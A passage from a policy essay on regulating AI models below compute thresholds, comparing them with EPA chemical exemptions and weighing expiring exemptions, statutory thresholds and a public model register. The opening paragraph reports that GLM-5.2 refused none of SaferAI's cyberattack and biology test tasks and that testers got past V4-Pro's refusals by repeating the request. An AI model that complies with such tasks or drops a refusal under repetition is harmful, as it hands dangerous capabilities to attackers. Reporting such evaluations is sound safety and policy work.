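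Once a model's weights are public, a developer's promises mean little, because the developer can put conditions in the license but can't see who breaks them. It also can't rely on the model to refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack and biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Conditions that only closed models can meet would in effect restrict open release, so regulators who insist on them should openly weigh the loss of its benefits.

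### A usable power to withdraw

EPA's failure to revoke the old PFAS exemptions suggests that the power to withdraw an exemption is not enough if the regulator must justify each withdrawal with little data. The European Commission would have the same difficulty with a model trained on less than 10^25 FLOP, because the developer doesn't have to run the tests that would justify imposing the heavier duties.

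Lawmakers could make such a power easier to use by having the lighter treatment expire, perhaps after a year. The developer would then have to show that its model still qualified, given what other people had learned to do with it, just as a company has to show that a chemical qualifies when it first applies for an exemption. Regulators could order changes to a closed model or shut it down, but with an open model they could only stop companies from hosting it, and copies would remain on private computers.

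The drawback is uncertainty for every business that builds on the model. A hospital that had built its records system around a small model, for example, would worry about losing the model. A similar concern led EPA to soften its revocation terms in 1995.

The threshold also needs to change over time, so lawmakers must decide who can change it. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a definition in a statute is slow and politically difficult to enact but harder to challenge in court, while a regulator's definition is more exposed to lawsuits. California and New York wrote 10^26 operations into their statutes. If compute needs fall as quickly as DeepSeek's models suggest, a legislature that revisits the figure every few years will update it too late each time.

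### A public register

Because companies can keep an exempted chemical's identity confidential, outside scientists often can't tell what to study. A register would be the simplest remedy for AI. McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers register a model before releasing it and confirm the entry twice a year. The public could search a list of models, but most of the details would stay confidential. Businesses would have to check that the models they use are on the list, so an unregistered developer would lose customers and risk a fine.

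The same proposal lists several drawbacks. A register could leak trade secrets, or techniques that help someone else build a dangerous model. It takes staff to run, and if it requires too much of small developers, it will slow them down or tempt them not to comply.

The suggested criteria would also need updating. V4-Pro is below all three of the general ones, with about a tenth of the compute, a third of the training tokens and a twentieth of the active parameters. It would have to register only if someone showed that it makes cyberattacks easier, which AISI's results might do. (McKernon and colleagues chose the numbers in 2024 as an example and said that governments would have to keep changing them.)

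A register for sub-threshold models could require much less information, perhaps the developer's name, the amount of compute, the kind of training data and whether the weights are public. It would add little to what is known about prominent open-weight models, since AISI and Epoch AI found and tested those without a register. It would help more with closed models that a small company sells to a few businesses, because outside researchers may never hear about them.
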